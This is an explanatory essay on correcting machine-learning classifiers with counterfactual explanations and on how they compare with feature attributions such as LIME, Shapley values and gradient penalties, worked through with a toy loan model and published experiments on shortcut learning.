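# Correcting machine-learning models with counterfactual explanations, and how these differ from feature attributions

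## What a counterfactual explanation is, and why it might help to correct a model

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input to a machine-learning model would have to differ for the model to give a different output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) use the example of a loan applicant who learns that she was refused because her income was £30,000, and that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. They had in mind people affected by automated decisions, who may want to understand a decision, dispute it or get a better one next time (advice for this last purpose is called recourse). People don't need to know how the model works inside to do any of these things.

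Counterfactual explanations can also help whoever builds or maintains the model. If a change that should make no difference turns a refusal into an approval, the model has a fault, and the counterfactual gives a fair idea of what it is. A person could point out the fault, and their feedback could be used to retrain the model. Wachter and colleagues, however, recommended counterfactuals for lay people, and associated debugging with other kinds of explanation, mainly simplified approximations that programmers can read. The usefulness of counterfactuals as advice to applicants therefore does not show how well they work for correcting models.

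### Definitions, with a small loan model

A classifier is a function f that assigns every input x to one of a fixed number of classes, such as "approve" and "refuse". With two classes it typically computes a score and compares it with a threshold. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the output switches from one class to the other. A feature attribution gives each feature of an input a score for how much it contributed to the model's output for that input. A counterfactual is an altered copy of an input, as close to the original as possible, for which the model gives a different, chosen output. In symbols, for an input x and a desired output y′, it is the x′ that

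minimises d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′,

where d is a measure of how far apart two inputs are.

For example, an invented model for loan applications has two features: yearly income in tens of thousands, and a postcode flag, which is 1 for applicants who live in certain districts and 0 for everyone else.

score = 0.5 × income + 2 × flag − 4

The model approves the loan if the score is 0 or above. An applicant with income 5 and flag 0 scores 2.5 + 0 − 4 = −1.5, so the model refuses the loan. Raising the income to 8 brings the score to exactly 0 and flips the decision. Changing the flag to 1 while leaving the income at 5 also flips it, with a score of 0.5. The decision boundary lies at income 8 without the flag and at income 4 with it, so living in a flagged postcode raises the score as much as an extra 40,000 in income.

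Which of these changes is closest depends on d. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (the median distance of its values from their own median), then adding up the results. A change of a given size therefore counts for less in a feature that varies a lot in the data. Suppose half of the applicants in the data have the flag. Its median absolute deviation is then 0.5, so changing it gives a distance of 1 / 0.5 = 2. If the median absolute deviation of income is 2, the rise from 5 to 8 gives a distance of 3 / 2 = 1.5, and the income counterfactual is closer. If it is 1, the same rise gives a distance of 3, and the flag counterfactual is closer, even though the model is the same.

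With two features one can read all this off the formula. For a neural network, Wachter and colleagues search for the counterfactual by holding the trained model fixed and adjusting the input so as to minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalises an output that misses the target (here f is the model's numerical score), and the second penalises distance from the original input. They solve for x′, increase the weight λ, and solve again until the output is close enough to y′. The search can get stuck in a poor solution, so they start it from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as further counterfactuals for the same input.

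### A claim about the model, which may be false of the world

In everyday speech, a counterfactual is a claim about the world, such as "had the applicant earned more, she would have kept up her repayments." Judging whether it is true requires some knowledge of causes and effects. The counterfactuals defined above concern only what the model would return for a different input. Wachter and colleagues compare them to claims about a person's beliefs. If somebody trusts an acquaintance because she is a Capricorn, it is true that he would not trust her if he thought she was a Leo, whether or not star signs have anything to do with honesty.

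Likewise, changing the flag to 1 flips the loan model's output, although moving house does not pay off an applicant's debts. The income counterfactual holds the postcode constant, but an applicant who raised her income to 8 might do so by taking a job in another town, which would change her postcode. Because counterfactuals describe only how the model responds to changed inputs, they can be computed without causal knowledge. This also makes them relevant to repair, because the faults in question occur where a change in the inputs changes the model's output but not the correct answer.

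A counterfactual shows only some of the features on which a prediction depends. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, using data known to produce classifiers biased against black students. They then searched for the changes that would bring each student's prediction to the average. For one black student with a grade-point average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, the search returned a grade-point average of 3.4, an exam score of 33.4 and a change of race to white. This is evidence that the prediction for this student depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, but that does not show that race was irrelevant to their predictions. In the loan model, for example, if changing income counts as the smaller change, the search returns "income 8"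 and leaves out the flag, even though the flag has a weight of 2 in the formula.

Wachter and colleagues themselves doubted that explaining single decisions is the best way to uncover systematic bias, and thought large-scale statistical analysis was more promising. Their doubt is reasonable, and it also applies to correcting a model, because each counterfactual concerns a single input, while a fault worth correcting is a pattern across many inputs.

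### Shortcuts and groups

The most important pattern here is the shortcut, a feature that the model relies on because it correlates with the label in the training data, even though it does not determine the label. Photographs of seagulls tend to show a beach, so a classifier can do well by recognising beaches. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, point out that standard statistical learning has no concept to explain what is wrong with this, since training favours any feature that predicts the label. They instead use a criterion from causal reasoning, roughly that an association is spurious if changing the feature would not change the correct label.

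Suppose that loan officers decided 100 past cases on the applicants' means alone, and that the better-off applicants mostly happened to live in the flagged districts:

| Correct decision | Flag 1 | Flag 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 45 | 5 |
| Refuse | 5 | 45 |

A rule that ignores income and approves everyone with the flag is right in 45 + 45 = 90 cases out of 100. Each cell of the table is a group of examples that share a label and a value of the shortcut feature. The rule is always right in two of the groups and always wrong in the other two, so its average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies within each group, is (100 + 0 + 100 + 0) / 4 = 50%. The rule would also be right 50% of the time if the bank started receiving equal numbers of applications from all four groups.

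Average group accuracy reveals the fault at once, but someone must first suspect the postcode and sort the cases by it. With photographs, there may be no record of which ones show a beach. An explanation could give someone a reason to suspect the postcode or the beach.

### The correction loop

In the correction loop, a model explains its outputs, a person responds, the model changes accordingly, and the cycle repeats. The idea goes back to a 2010 proposal by Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, in *Explanatory Debugging*. They objected that the user of a spam filter can mark a decision as wrong but cannot tell the filter why. They built a program that labelled passages in transcripts of research subjects, listed the words behind each label, and let people add or delete reasons.

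The first results were mixed. Kulesza and colleagues had 74 people try different versions of the program. In one version, which also displayed the program's confidence and how often it used each label, people's explanations improved its F1 score (a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall) by 18% on average, compared with using their corrected labels alone. Individual results ranged from a loss of 33% to a gain of 204%. The other three versions produced no significant improvement, and many of the corrections did more harm than good.

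Five years later, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, set out principles for the system's explanations and the user's corrections. Explanations should be true to the model and as complete as possible without overwhelming the reader. Corrections should be easy to make and undo, the system should always act on them, and the user should see what each one changed. Their prototype, EluciDebug, sorted messages into a hockey and a baseball folder and showed each word's weight for each folder as a bar. Dragging a bar upwards had the same effect as adding imaginary occurrences of the word to that folder's training messages.

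Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people half an hour to improve a classifier that had started with only ten labelled messages. The 40 who used EluciDebug reached an average F1 score of 0.85, against 0.77 for the 37 who could only label messages, and they labelled far fewer (47 on average, against 182). They also understood the classifier better. But the prototype began with only ten words as features. When the researchers later retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages, the label-only group's classifiers scored higher, at 0.94 against 0.87. Explanations made each action more effective, but enough ordinary labels made up the difference.

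This last result may not carry over to shortcuts, which the experiment was not designed to study. If the bank collects more labelled cases of the same kind, nine in ten of them will again agree with the postcode rule.

### What a counterfactual could add to the loop

The refused applicant from before has income 5 and flag 0. A person sees her record next to a copy with the flag changed to 1, which the model approves, and is asked for the right decision on the copy. The person answers "refuse", because the income is the same. The copy, labelled "refuse", becomes a new training example of a refused applicant with flag 1. The past data contain only five such applicants.

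Now suppose that people judge 40 such copies of refused applicants, and 40 copies of approved applicants with the flag changed from 1 to 0. All four groups then have 45 members, and the postcode rule is right in 90 of 180 cases, no better than chance. Retraining on these data no longer rewards the model for relying on the flag. People can make this correction by deciding on one application at a time, without having to find the fault in a formula or adjust any weights.

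This best case depends on the search returning the right copies. In the loan model, changing the flag alone flips the decision only for incomes of at least 4 but below 8. Even there, the search may propose a higher income instead, and the person will then rightly agree with the model and learn nothing about the postcode. By the standards of explanatory debugging, a single counterfactual is easy to understand but far from complete. Showing several different ones for each input, as Wachter and colleagues recommend for applicants, would help, but it would also give the person judging them more work.

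### Where the proposal stands in the literature

Research on such loops had grown considerably by the time Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) surveyed it in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*. They organise the field around four kinds of explanation: attributions to input features, attributions to the training examples that most influenced an output, rules that summarise the whole model, and attributions to higher-level concepts.

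*Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* describes a system called CAIPI, which comes close to the loan example. CAIPI might show a person that a classifier mistook a husky for a wolf because of the snow in the background. The person marks the snow as irrelevant. CAIPI then makes a few copies of the picture with the snow randomised, gives them the correct label and retrains the classifier on them. These copies resemble counterfactuals, but the person responds to an attribution, and CAIPI makes the copies afterwards, only as training data.

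*Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* covers counterfactuals only in passing, for instance when it describes a method that extracts rules for how an input would have to change to get the opposite label. Its section on related topics lists them among the explanations that the survey has "not delved into", but adds that they have recently shown promise for designing new forms of interaction. It supports this only by citing three works, each of which covers a part of the loop. Kaushik and colleagues had people rewrite texts with as few changes as possible so that a different label applied, without showing them any model's explanation. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Polyjuice*, built a language model that generates altered sentences, though according to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) it does so independently of the classifier under study, which is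 used only to filter the results. De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, ask people which route to a better decision they would prefer, and use the answers to improve the advice without changing the classifier.

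## Choosing between counterfactuals and feature attributions

Most research on correcting models through their explanations has used feature attributions, so choosing counterfactuals instead needs a reason. People make different corrections depending on which kind of explanation they see, and each kind can hide a shortcut that the other would reveal.

### How gradients, LIME and Shapley values work

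The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output rises or falls as one feature changes slightly. In the loan model, the score rises by 0.5 for every extra 10,000 of income and by 2 for the flag, for every applicant. In a neural network, the gradient differs from input to input, but computing it takes little more time than making a prediction. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) computed it for a small picture of a digit in 0.000045 seconds, while a LIME explanation took 1.54 seconds.

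LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) works without access to the inside of the model. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, describe how it does this. LIME divides the input into components that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or the objects in a picture. It makes many copies in which some components are missing, and runs the model f on each. It then fits a simple linear model g to the results by minimising

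Σ k(x, x′) (f(x′) − g(x′))²

over the copies x′, where k(x, x′) is larger for copies that resemble the original x. The model g may use only a few components, and its coefficients are the attributions.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Here the "payoff" is the difference between the output for one input and the average output. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, give the value of feature j as

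φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where d is the number of features and the sum runs over all sets S of features other than j. The term v(S) is the average output when the features in S have the values of this input and the others vary. In other words, one reveals the feature values one at a time, notes how far each moves the expected output, and averages over all possible orders.

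Suppose that the mean income of loan applicants is 6, that half of them have the flag, and that income and postcode are now independent. The average score is 0.5 × 6 + 2 × 0.5 − 4 = 0. Revealing that the refused applicant's income is 5 lowers the expected score to −0.5. Revealing that her flag is 0 lowers it by another 1.0, to −1.5. The steps are the same size in either order, so her Shapley values are −0.5 for income and −1.0 for postcode. In any linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times its difference from the baseline (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023, *Increasing Performance And Sample Efficiency With Model-agnostic Interactive Feature Attributions*).

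A second applicant has income 2 and also lacks the flag:

| Applicant | Score | Shapley value of income | Shapley value of postcode | Score with the flag changed to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 5, flag 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 (approved) |
| Income 2, flag 0 | −3.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 (refused) |

The postcode lowers both applicants' scores by the same amount, but changing it reverses only the first applicant's decision. A Shapley value is a feature's share of the score, whereas a counterfactual is a change that is enough to alter the output. Someone looking for faults could notice the model's reliance on postcodes in either applicant's attributions, but would need the counterfactual to see that the first applicant was refused a loan because of her postcode.

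### Necessity and sufficiency

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan, Tan and Sharma, 2020) describes this difference in terms of necessity and sufficiency. A feature's value is necessary for an output to the extent that changing it alone changes the output. It is sufficient to the extent that keeping it fixed preserves the output, however the other features change. The first applicant's flag value of 0 was necessary for her refusal, because she would have got the loan with a 1. The second applicant's flag value was not necessary for his refusal, but his income of 2 was sufficient, because the model refuses him with either postcode. On this account, counterfactual methods look for necessary values, while LIME and Shapley values come closer to measuring sufficiency.

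Mothilal and Tan measured how much counterfactuals and feature attributions differ for models trained on three income and credit datasets, Adult-Income (8 features), LendingClub (8) and German-Credit (20). For 200 random test cases from each dataset, they ranked the features with LIME and with SHAP, a widely used implementation of Shapley values. They then searched for counterfactuals with the method of Wachter and colleagues and with DiCE, which returns several counterfactuals at once and favours ones that differ from each other. To measure the necessity of a top-ranked feature, they let the search change only that feature and counted how often it found a counterfactual. To measure sufficiency, they let the search change every feature except that one and recorded how much less often it found a counterfactual.

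In German-Credit, changing any one of the top three features produced a counterfactual in at most half of the attempts, and often in fewer than 30%. Changing the features outside the top three produced one almost every time. Holding a top feature fixed made hardly any difference in German-Credit or Adult-Income, so its sufficiency was close to zero. LendingClub differs because one feature dominates, the loan grade that the lender assigns. LIME ranked the grade first for 98% of the test cases and SHAP for 73%. Changing LIME's top feature was nearly always enough to produce one counterfactual, but its sufficiency still stayed below 20% with DiCE.

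So a high rank does not mean that changing the feature will change the output. But this does not show that LIME and SHAP ranked the features wrongly. German-Credit has 18 features, and a model that uses many features will rarely depend on any one of them. The experiment also had no independent record of what the models relied on, so it could not check the accuracy of either kind of explanation.

The disagreement matters more for a model with over 200 features that predicts whether a hospital will admit a patient. DiCE gave most importance to features recorded at triage, LIME to the patient's chief complaint, and SHAP to demographic features. Someone using DiCE or LIME to check this model for demographic bias might have overlooked the issue.

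Watson and colleagues prove that the term v(S) in the Shapley formula is a measure of sufficiency. A Shapley value is therefore the average amount by which a feature adds to the sufficiency of sets of other features. They object that this average weights all sets equally, including many that are irrelevant. Their method, LENS, lists the smallest combinations of conditions that lead to the output with at least a chosen probability. It also reports the list's necessity, which they define as the share of cases with that output that the list covers.

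Suppose there are six applicants, one with the flag and one without it at each of the incomes 2, 5 and 9. The loan model refuses both applicants with income 2 and the one with income 5 and no flag. "Flag 0" is a poor explanation of these refusals because only two of the three applicants without the flag are refused. With a threshold of 90%, LENS would return "income 2" and "income 5 and flag 0", which together cover every refusal. This list shows which applicants the postcode makes a difference for, while the Shapley value of −1.0 does not.

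Sufficiency alone can also conceal a shortcut. Suppose that a classifier labels an X-ray "ill" if it contains either a lesion or a certain hospital's mark, and that one X-ray contains both. The lesion suffices for the output, so a search for the smallest sufficient set may return the lesion and leave out the mark. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* addresses this kind of gap. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) measures the insufficiency of a set of features, Δsuf, by how far the output moves from the original when only those features keep their values. It measures their lack of necessity, Δnec, by how far the output remains from the average when those features vary and the others keep their values. The method then looks for a small set that minimises

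α Δsuf + (1 − α) Δnec,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. For the X-ray, any α strictly between these limits picks out the lesion and the mark together, if the set may contain two features.

A counterfactual for this X-ray would also have to remove both the lesion and the mark. The person judging it would see that the lesion was gone and agree that the label should change, so they would have no reason to object to the mark's removal. Counterfactuals therefore expose the model's reliance on the mark more readily on X-rays that have the mark but no lesion.

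### The correction that each explanation invites

People naturally correct a bad attribution by saying "do not use this feature", and a bad counterfactual by saying "this altered case still has the old label". An instruction about a feature covers all its values, so one correction can achieve a lot. But it is too strong for a feature that deserves some weight. If the loan model gave income twice the weight it should, marking income as irrelevant would also be a mistake, because the weight should be halved rather than removed.

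Michiels and colleagues show this for linear models, where CAIPI's edited copies push the weight of a marked feature towards zero even when the right weight isn't zero. They let the expert state the right attribution instead. For an input with target y and a correct attribution R for one feature, they add a copy in which that feature has its baseline value and the target is y − R. When R is zero, this is the same as CAIPI's correction. Their method outperformed CAIPI in simulations that supplied the right attributions, but a loan officer would find it hard to say how many points a postcode or an income should contribute.

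Judging an altered application is closer to a loan officer's ordinary work than judging a feature attribution, but the officer's answer applies to only one case, and the training algorithm has to generalise from it.

### Correcting a model through its attributions

CAIPI typically picks inputs about which the classifier is uncertain and explains its predictions with LIME. If a prediction is wrong, the person only supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the irrelevant components. CAIPI then retrains the classifier on copies of the input that keep the label but replace each marked component with a random value, a fixed alternative, or the value from another training example of the same class.

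Teso and Kersting tested such copies on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They added a patch to a random corner of each picture. The patch's shade depended on the class in the training data but was random in the test data. Without correction, the network classified 48% of the test pictures correctly. Adding one edited copy of each training picture raised this to 82%. With three copies it reached 85%, according to *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020). These were ideal conditions, since a program supplied a complete correction for every training picture.

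For the first loan applicant, marking the postcode as irrelevant would produce the same training example as judging the counterfactual, with income 5, flag 1 and the label "refuse". This example is a false counterfactual, meaning that it changes the model's output but not the correct label. For the second applicant, CAIPI would add a copy with income 2 and flag 1, also labelled "refuse". The label is right, but the model already refuses this copy.

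CAIPI's copies thus resemble false counterfactuals, but CAIPI does not choose them for flipping the output. Teso and Kersting suggest in a footnote that creating only the copies that influence the current model may be more efficient, and leave the idea to future work. A counterfactual search makes this selection, and counterfactual knowledge distillation, a later method for image classifiers, builds on such a search. However, someone has to judge each counterfactual, because the search may also change features that matter. CAIPI can reuse the old label as long as the marked component really is irrelevant.

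Ross and colleagues correct the model without making any copies. A person fills in a mask A, in which Aₙd is 1 if feature d should be irrelevant to example n, and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σd (Aₙd · ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

The first term penalises wrong predictions: yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives that class. The second term penalises gradients with respect to the marked features. The last is a common penalty on large model parameters θᵢ. Ross and colleagues recommend choosing λ₁ to make the first two terms roughly equal in size. The normal method is to compare accuracies on held-out data, but those data usually contain the same shortcut.

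The penalty can use cases that have no counterfactual. If a logistic function turns the loan score into a probability of approval p, the postcode's gradient in the middle term is 2(1 − 2p), which is 1.27 for the first applicant and 1.81 for the second. The second applicant's case therefore also trains the model to rely less on postcodes, although changing his postcode would not flip the decision.

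Ross and colleagues found that an uncorrected network trained on pictures of digits with similar corner patches reached 99.6% accuracy in training but 55% on test pictures with random patches. The penalty restored test accuracy to about 96%, the level of a network trained without patches. Marking every example may not be necessary. In a toy dataset of coloured squares, marking 50 examples (0.2% of the data) was enough to switch the network from one rule to another, provided that every training batch included some of them.

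Schramowski and colleagues applied a version of the penalty to a shortcut that nobody had deliberately added to the data. Their network distinguished healthy from diseased sugar beet leaves in hyperspectral images (which record many wavelengths of light) with 99% accuracy, but it relied partly on the background around the leaf tissue. The correction lowered this accuracy to 95%. When the researchers replaced the background values with averages over the full training images, the corrected network scored 82% and the original 50%. When they used averages over the background alone, the corrected network scored 87% and the original 81%. The corrected network did better in both tests, but the size of its advantage depended heavily on how they neutralised the background.

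### How the attribution methods compare

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compares six correction methods on the two datasets with planted patches and on ISIC19, a collection of skin-lesion photographs that already contains shortcuts. Four of the methods penalise attributions to irrelevant regions, one rewards attributions to relevant regions, and one adds CAIPI's edited copies to the training data. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for three of the methods.

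| Training | Digits with patches | Clothing with patches | ISIC19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On pictures without patches | 98.8 | 89.1 | – |
| No correction | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 |
| CAIPI's edited copies | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 |
| Reward for relevant regions (HINT) | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 |

With full feedback, the gradient penalty and the edited copies did about equally well, but the penalty overcame the patches with a few dozen corrections, while the copies needed considerably more. When the feedback marked only part of the patch, the penalty did almost as well as before. The copies improved accuracy on the digits by only 6.7 percentage points instead of 20, because the unmarked part still indicated the class. Counterfactuals added to training as extra examples may likewise need many judgements, and they may change only part of a shortcut.

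None of the six methods raised accuracy on ISIC19, but Friedrich and colleagues still count the corrected models' lower attribution to the known shortcut as a success. This is weak evidence, because a method can suppress the attribution it penalises without removing the model's reliance on the shortcut. On the digits, the gradient penalty reduced attention to the patches from 23% to zero when measured with gradients, but only from 60% to 32% when measured with LIME.

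In another test, they replaced the correct feedback with arbitrary masks. One penalty method, CDEP, still improved accuracy on the digits by 17.8 points, compared with 18.2 points with correct feedback. The improvement is therefore very unlikely to have come from the information in the feedback.

### Shortcuts that attributions can miss

Attributions that score only the parts of an input are at a disadvantage when the model reacts to something absent. LIME removes components that are present, so it cannot score a word that the message lacks. But the gradients that Ross and colleagues computed also picked out words outside a message that would have affected its classification. A counterfactual can add the missing word and show the person the result.

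A heat map that highlights a bird does not show whether the classifier is responding to the bird's shape, its size or the colour of its feathers. A person who wants the classifier to ignore the colour cannot mark the bird as irrelevant, but a counterfactual that changes only the colour would isolate the fault. Friedrich and colleagues limited their comparison to shortcuts that occupy a separate region of the picture, so their results do not cover such cases.

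Even when a shortcut lies in a separate region, a feature attribution helps only if the person recognises the shortcut as one. Many remedies also require knowing what the shortcut is, so it has to be detected first (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024). In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models that demonstrably relied on planted shortcuts, then tested feature attributions, explanations by concepts and rankings of influential training examples. These methods were ineffective when the user did not know what to look for, especially when the shortcut was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also raised false alarms about models that did not rely on the shortcut.

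*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some such explanations may detect unknown shortcuts, and offers a measure for comparing them. How useful an explanation seems depends partly on whether one measures the information it contains or what a person notices. Adebayo's experiments did not include counterfactuals, so they do not directly support using them. A person may overlook a slight change in blur between an image and its counterfactual as easily as signs of blur in a heat map.

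Ross and colleagues avoid the problem without anyone having to recognise the shortcut in advance. They train a model, train another with a penalty on the features that had the largest gradients, and repeat. An expert then chooses among the models, which are accurate for different reasons. On the digits, the second model was as accurate as one trained without patches, but a later model began to use the patches again, so the expert still has to examine the models closely.

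### Theorems on the limits of attributions

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether we can use attributions to infer what happens when a feature changes. Their main theorem concerns methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output. It is linear if, in a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a line from a baseline to the input, then multiply each feature's average by the difference between its input and baseline values.

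In a model whose only feature is income, completeness requires income's attribution to equal the model's output minus its average output. Two such models could both give a score of −1 at income 5 and an average score of 0, even if the score rises with income around that point in one model and falls in the other. Income's attribution is −1 in both, so it can't show whether a higher income would raise the score. Linearity extends this problem to models that add up many such single-feature functions.

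Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently flexible models such as ordinary neural networks, no way of reading these attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing about whether a model relies on a suspected shortcut near a given input. The theorem concerns the worst case and does not apply to linear models, including the loan model, but the researchers also observed failures on eight standard datasets. They recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on many altered inputs. When repairing a model, this favours checking a suspected feature by changing it, as a counterfactual does.

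Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove another theorem that also applies to counterfactuals, in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*. They consider a program that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. The quickest way to fix a rejected picture is to lighten the background if it is slightly lighter than the person, and to darken it if it is slightly darker. An attribution that changed gradually from one recommendation to the other would have to pass through zero, where it would give no direction.

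Fokkema and colleagues prove that for some continuous models, no attribution method can both point to a helpful change whenever one is within reach and vary continuously with the input. Counterfactuals always point to such a change, so for these models they must sometimes change abruptly between similar inputs. This is awkward for recourse, because two nearly identical applicants may get opposite advice. It does less harm when repairing a model, because the two counterfactuals give the person two aspects of the model to check.

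*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features correlate strongly with each other, as shortcuts do with the features that ought to decide the label, no ranking of features can be faithful to the model, stable and complete all at once. The proof relies on the existence of comparably good models that use the features differently. For example, one loan model might rely mainly on income and another on postcode, and both could fit the past decisions about equally well. Since every cycle of the correction loop retrains the model, a change in the ranking may reflect a switch between such models and not the person's correction. Counterfactuals can change between training runs for the same reason, although the theorem is only about rankings.

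### What counterfactuals leave out

A single counterfactual leaves out other features that matter and does not measure a feature's overall weight. A person shown a counterfactual with a different postcode does not learn whether postcode matters for most applicants or only for those near the decision boundary.

Mothilal and Tan try to measure feature importance by generating several counterfactuals for each input and counting how often each feature changes. The result depends strongly on the method used to generate the counterfactuals. In German-Credit, the two features that DiCE changed most often, in 98% of the test cases, ranked 13th and 18th in LIME. The correlation between DiCE's scores and those of LIME or SHAP was below 0.25. Scores from the method of Wachter and colleagues also agreed more with LIME's and SHAP's than with DiCE's. Since DiCE is designed to produce varied counterfactuals,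 how often a feature changes may depend as much on the search as on the model.

It therefore makes sense to use attributions to list suspected features, then change each one directly and see whether the output changes. A counterfactual search can add features that the attributions missed, especially absent features and changes of colour or size. If the shortcut occupies a known region, the gradient penalty is the more efficient correction, judging by the comparison by Friedrich and colleagues. Counterfactuals seem better suited to cases where a person can judge an altered example but could not mark the fault as a feature. Neither Friedrich and colleagues nor Mothilal and Tan tested this by having people correct the same model with both kinds of explanation.

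## Generating the counterfactuals: what the surveys offer and which properties matter

A person can correct a model only through the counterfactuals they see. They can find the loan model's fault, for example, only if the generator changes the postcode. Many generators exist, but much of the research on them is aimed at recourse, and a change that is good advice for an applicant can be a poor test of the model.

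### What the surveys cover

*If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) reviews 100 methods for generating counterfactuals, while two reviews from the year before covered 52 between them. One of those earlier reviews, *A survey of algorithmic recourse* by Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), starts from a software engineer whose bank has refused her a mortgage and who wants to know why, and what she can do to get one. It sorts more than 50 papers by the models each method works on, the constraints it can respect, how it searches and what access to the model it needs. Karimi and colleagues conclude that methods for differentiable models, such as neural networks, are the most common, and that every method trades one desirable property for another. They warn against reading the survey as a ranking, because nobody had compared the methods under the same conditions.

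Later surveys have kept the same focus. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (Verma, Boonsanong and colleagues, 2024) treats counterfactuals and recourse together. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues) is also written with affected people in mind, and describes severe robustness problems in the leading methods. *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2024) covers data in the form of networks, such as molecules. It discusses 19 quality measures and 14 methods, most of which the team ran in a common software library.

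None of these reviews aims to compare generators by how well people can correct a model using the counterfactuals they produce. There is little evidence even on ordinary users. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* mainly criticizes researchers for rarely testing their methods on people. It also criticizes how they define plausibility, handle sparsity, assess coverage (roughly, the share of inputs for which a method finds a good counterfactual) and compare methods.

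Published scores can't easily fill the gap. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) notes that many methods optimise particular measures, and that papers introducing a method generally show it doing better on the measures they have selected. Even very similar methods can return clearly different counterfactuals for the same input, so for someone looking for a shortcut, the choice of method may determine whether it appears at all.

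The surveys are still useful, because many methods can serve both purposes. Karimi and colleagues distinguish between contrastive explanations, which describe a profile that would have got the loan, and consequential recommendations, which describe actions that would lead to it. Recommendations need a causal model, because one action can change several features at once. Contrastive explanations assume that each feature can change on its own. This is a weakness in advice, but it suits correction, because a copy of a profile in which only the postcode has changed separates the effect of the postcode from that of income. According to Karimi and colleagues, the vast majority of the literature deals with contrastive explanations.

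### Six properties and their measures

Researchers mostly judge counterfactuals by the properties in this table, where x is the original input, x′ is the counterfactual and Δ is the change from x to x′.

| Property | Requirement | A common measure |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The model gives the desired output | Share of attempts with f(x′) = y′ |
| Proximity | The copy is close to the original | d(x, x′) |
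| Sparsity | Few features change | Number of features j with x′ⱼ ≠ xⱼ |
| Plausibility | The copy resembles inputs that really occur | Average distance from x′ to its k nearest training examples |
| Diversity | Several counterfactuals for one input differ from each other | Average distance between them, or 1 − cos(Δ₁, Δ₂) |
| Actionability | Only features that the person can change are different | x′ⱼ = xⱼ for every fixed feature j |

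When the aim is to correct a model, actionability is the first property to drop. A recourse method should leave an applicant's age alone because she can't become younger, but someone checking the model needs to know whether a different age would change the decision. In the law school example of Wachter and colleagues, the counterfactual revealed the model's dependence on race only because the search was allowed to change race.

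The bank could also do the reverse, fixing the features that should decide the case and letting the search change only the others. With income fixed at 5, the loan model's only counterfactual is the one with a different postcode. The bank would have to know that income should matter, but it wouldn't have to suspect the postcode in advance. This works for tables whose columns have clear meanings. In a photograph, locking a bird's pixels would fix not only the bird but also the light that falls on it, which the search might need to change.

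### Why the nearest counterfactual can hide the fault

Proximity has a more awkward role. Suppose distance is measured by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's standard deviation (2 for income and 0.5 for the flag) and adding the results. For the refused applicant, the higher income is again nearer than the changed postcode, at a distance of 1.5 compared with 2, so a search for the nearest counterfactual returns the higher income.

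Other applicants' counterfactuals need not reveal the fault either. An applicant with income i and no flag can get the loan by raising the income to 8, at a distance of (8 − i) / 2. If i is at least 4, changing only the flag also works, at a distance of 2, but the distance for the income change is never greater than that. If i is below 4, the applicant who changes the flag must also raise the income to 4, and the total distance is 2 + (4 − i) / 2, which equals (8 − i) / 2. Removing the flag doesn't help refused applicants who already have it. The bank could therefore collect a nearest counterfactual for every refused applicant and never see the postcode change.

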